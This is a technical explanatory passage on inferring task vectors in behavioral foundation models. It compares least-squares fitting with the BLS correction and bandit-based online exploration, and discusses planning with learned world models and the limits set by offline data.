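With fixed features, the usual way to find the task vector is least squares, which picks the $z$ whose rewards $\phi(s)\cdot z$ come closest to the true rewards across the recorded states. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that this can go wrong because the fit depends mostly on common states, even when the best policy depends on a rare one.

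An invented example with a single feature shows the effect:

| Place | Records | Feature | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellar | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 45 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Roof | 5 | −1 | 1 | −0.26 |

Least squares gives $z=(45\times0.4-5\times1)/50=0.26$. The agent therefore goes to the hall and gets a reward of 0.4 per step, although it would get 1 on the roof. Any negative $z$ would send it to the roof, but would fit the 45 hall records worse.

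Tu and colleagues proved that the loss from using a fitted reward $\hat r$ is at most

$$\lVert M^{\pi_{\hat r}}-M^{\pi_r}\rVert_1\cdot\lVert \hat r-r\rVert_\infty ,$$

where the first factor measures how differently the chosen policy and the best one spend their time. The loss is zero if either factor is zero, so an inaccurate reward does no harm if it leads to the right behaviour. Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance. The researchers' method, BLS, uses a substitute. It splits the recorded states into a high-reward set $G$ and the rest, $N$, and minimises

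$$\log\sum_{s\in G}e^{-\phi(s)\cdot z}+\log\sum_{s\in N}e^{\phi(s)\cdot z}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_s\big[(\phi(s)\cdot z-\phi(s)\cdot z_{\text{LS}})^2\big].$$

The two logarithms push fitted rewards up in $G$ and down in $N$, and the last term keeps $z$ near the least-squares solution $z_{\text{LS}}$. In the example, with only the roof in $G$, a weight of $\lambda=3$ gives $z\approx-0.21$ and the agent goes to the roof. With $\lambda=10$, $z$ is 0.11 and the agent stays in the hall.

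The correction takes about a second and leaves the networks unchanged. On nine groups of navigation and manipulation tasks, it raised the average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8% with forward–backward features, and from 32.6% to 45.3% with features from a newer method, TD-JEPA. Success rates fell on some tasks, including one maze where the forward–backward rate dropped from 51.5% to 45.7%. With a third set of features, BLS reached 39.1%, slightly above the 37.7% of an agent trained directly to reach goals, while least squares reached 31.1%. On these tasks, much of the apparent loss in performance from leaving the reward unspecified came from the last calculation, not the training.

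Adding features didn't help least squares. In one maze its success rate peaked at 74% with 50 features and fell to 9% with 500, while BLS stayed near 80% or above throughout. The researchers had to choose $\lambda$ separately for each set of features, and sparse rewards needed a smaller $\lambda$ than dense rewards.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) searches for a better task vector in another way. It uses the forward–backward predictions to estimate how much reward each policy would earn, and penalises policies that stray from the recorded data. In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, this method averaged 40.2%, about the same as least squares, but it scored 34% rather than 8% on one group of tasks and 52% rather than 70% on another.

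### When the reward is somebody's live reaction

All these calculations need a set of recorded states with their rewards. If the reward is a formula, the program can simply apply it to the stored data, but this is impossible when the reward exists only at the moment the agent acts, such as a user's reaction or a price on the electricity market. Touati and Ollivier suggested running the exploration policy again for a while and recording the rewards. If the only exploration policy available acts at random, this could take very long and would spend time on differences that the model can't use.

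Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, let the model do this exploring itself. They treat the choice of task vector as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the task vector $\hat z$ from the rewards received so far, by least squares.
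2. Choose a task vector $z$ to try next, and let the model take one action with it.
3. Record the new state's features and the reward, which may be noisy.

The choice in step 2 balances what looks good against what is still unknown. At state $s$, the algorithm picks the $z$ with the highest

$$\psi(s,z)\cdot\hat z+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{\psi(s,z)^{\top}V^{-1}\psi(s,z)},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_k\phi(s_k)\phi(s_k)^{\top}.$$

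The first term is the estimated value of policy $\pi_z$. The second is large if the policy would collect features for which the agent has few rewards, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. If each feature marks one region of the map, $V$ is a list of visit counts, plus a constant $\lambda$.

Suppose a robot has received 15 rewards in the kitchen, averaging about 0.5, and none in the garden. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both 1, a policy with 5 expected discounted visits to the kitchen scores $5\times0.5+5/\sqrt{16}=3.75$. A policy with 4 expected discounted visits to the garden scores $0+4/\sqrt{1}=4$, so the robot tries the garden. After three visits there, each with a reward of 0, the garden policy's score falls to $4/\sqrt{4}=2$, and the robot goes back to the kitchen.

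Bagot and colleagues tested this on a nine-by-nine grid with nine features. They drew ten random reward functions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every reward. The agent settled on the best available policy after about 100 to 150 rewards. If 125 rewards were spread evenly over nine regions, each region would get about 14, and averaging them would cut the noise to 0.08. A person giving one reward every three seconds would take five to eight minutes to give 100 to 150. When the researchers switched the reward off to study exploration alone, the agent covered its features about as fast as a program that visited every cell, but it skipped some cells. It had no reason to visit every cell in a region because its features were the same throughout.

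This is a proof of concept. The grid has only 81 cells, every reward was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and no people took part. A person's reactions may drift, arrive late or depend on things the features don't record. Bagot and colleagues also had to tune $\beta$ by hand and choose $z$ from random samples, because a more direct search was unstable. They derived a limit on the total loss in terms of the uncertainty along the way, but have not yet shown that this limit stays small.

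According to Tu and colleagues, the earlier *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) also treats the problem as a bandit, by keeping a set of plausible rewards and choosing the task vector optimistically within it. If the person can judge recordings, a simpler option is to show her a few well-chosen stored states and calculate the task vector from her answers, as Kong and Yang's program does. Live exploration is worthwhile only when recordings aren't enough.

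### Planning with a learned model

A world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and it can be trained without a reward. Once a reward is available, a planner uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions, scores the predicted states, takes the first action of a high-scoring sequence and then plans again. ReQueST, which collects people's feedback on simulated behaviour, already relied on such a model.

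Because this approach doesn't compress the reward into a task vector, a planner could follow the rule "keep out of the hall", which was lost in the two-dimensional example, as long as the predicted states show which room the robot is in. But prediction errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time gets all 300 steps of an episode right only about 5% of the time. Frequent replanning limits the effect of these errors but adds computation.

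In the humanoid experiments, a planner with access to the true simulator earned 18% more reward than the smaller Meta Motivo. When Tirinzoni and colleagues gave the same planner a learned model, it performed poorly on every kind of task they tried, so the learned dynamics were more of a problem than the planning. Diffuser, which generates whole trajectories at once, earned little more than half of Meta Motivo's reward. These results may not hold for a slower or simpler robot because they come from one very unstable body. The researchers were also testing competitors to their own method.

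RLDP combines parts of both routes. It learns by predicting what comes next, as a world model does, but uses the predictions only to shape its features, not to plan. In the humanoid environment, its features were competitive overall with those from more complicated methods, although results varied widely between tasks.

### The data set the outer limit

The forward–backward method doesn't solve exploration, as Touati and Ollivier acknowledge, and neither do its successors. A network can't predict the result of an action unlike anything in its data, and a policy trained to maximise predicted values tends to choose actions for which the predictions are wrong. Jajoo and colleagues tested this with six datasets from simulated robots that covered only a narrow range of behaviour. RLDP beat all the other methods on five of the six, probably because its features never depend on predictions about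 actions missing from the data. The researchers also had to keep every method's policies close to the recorded behaviour, which makes the policies safer but less able to do anything new.

Even broad data may not be enough. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline version of the forward–backward method on all 30 million steps that their robot had recorded. It did substantially worse than the robot that had acted while it learned and could therefore discover its mistakes.

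Meta Motivo is weakest on movements very different from the recordings it was trained on, such as movements on the ground. It also senses only its own body, so no reward can make it fetch a cup, just as no reward could depend on lava when the features left it out.
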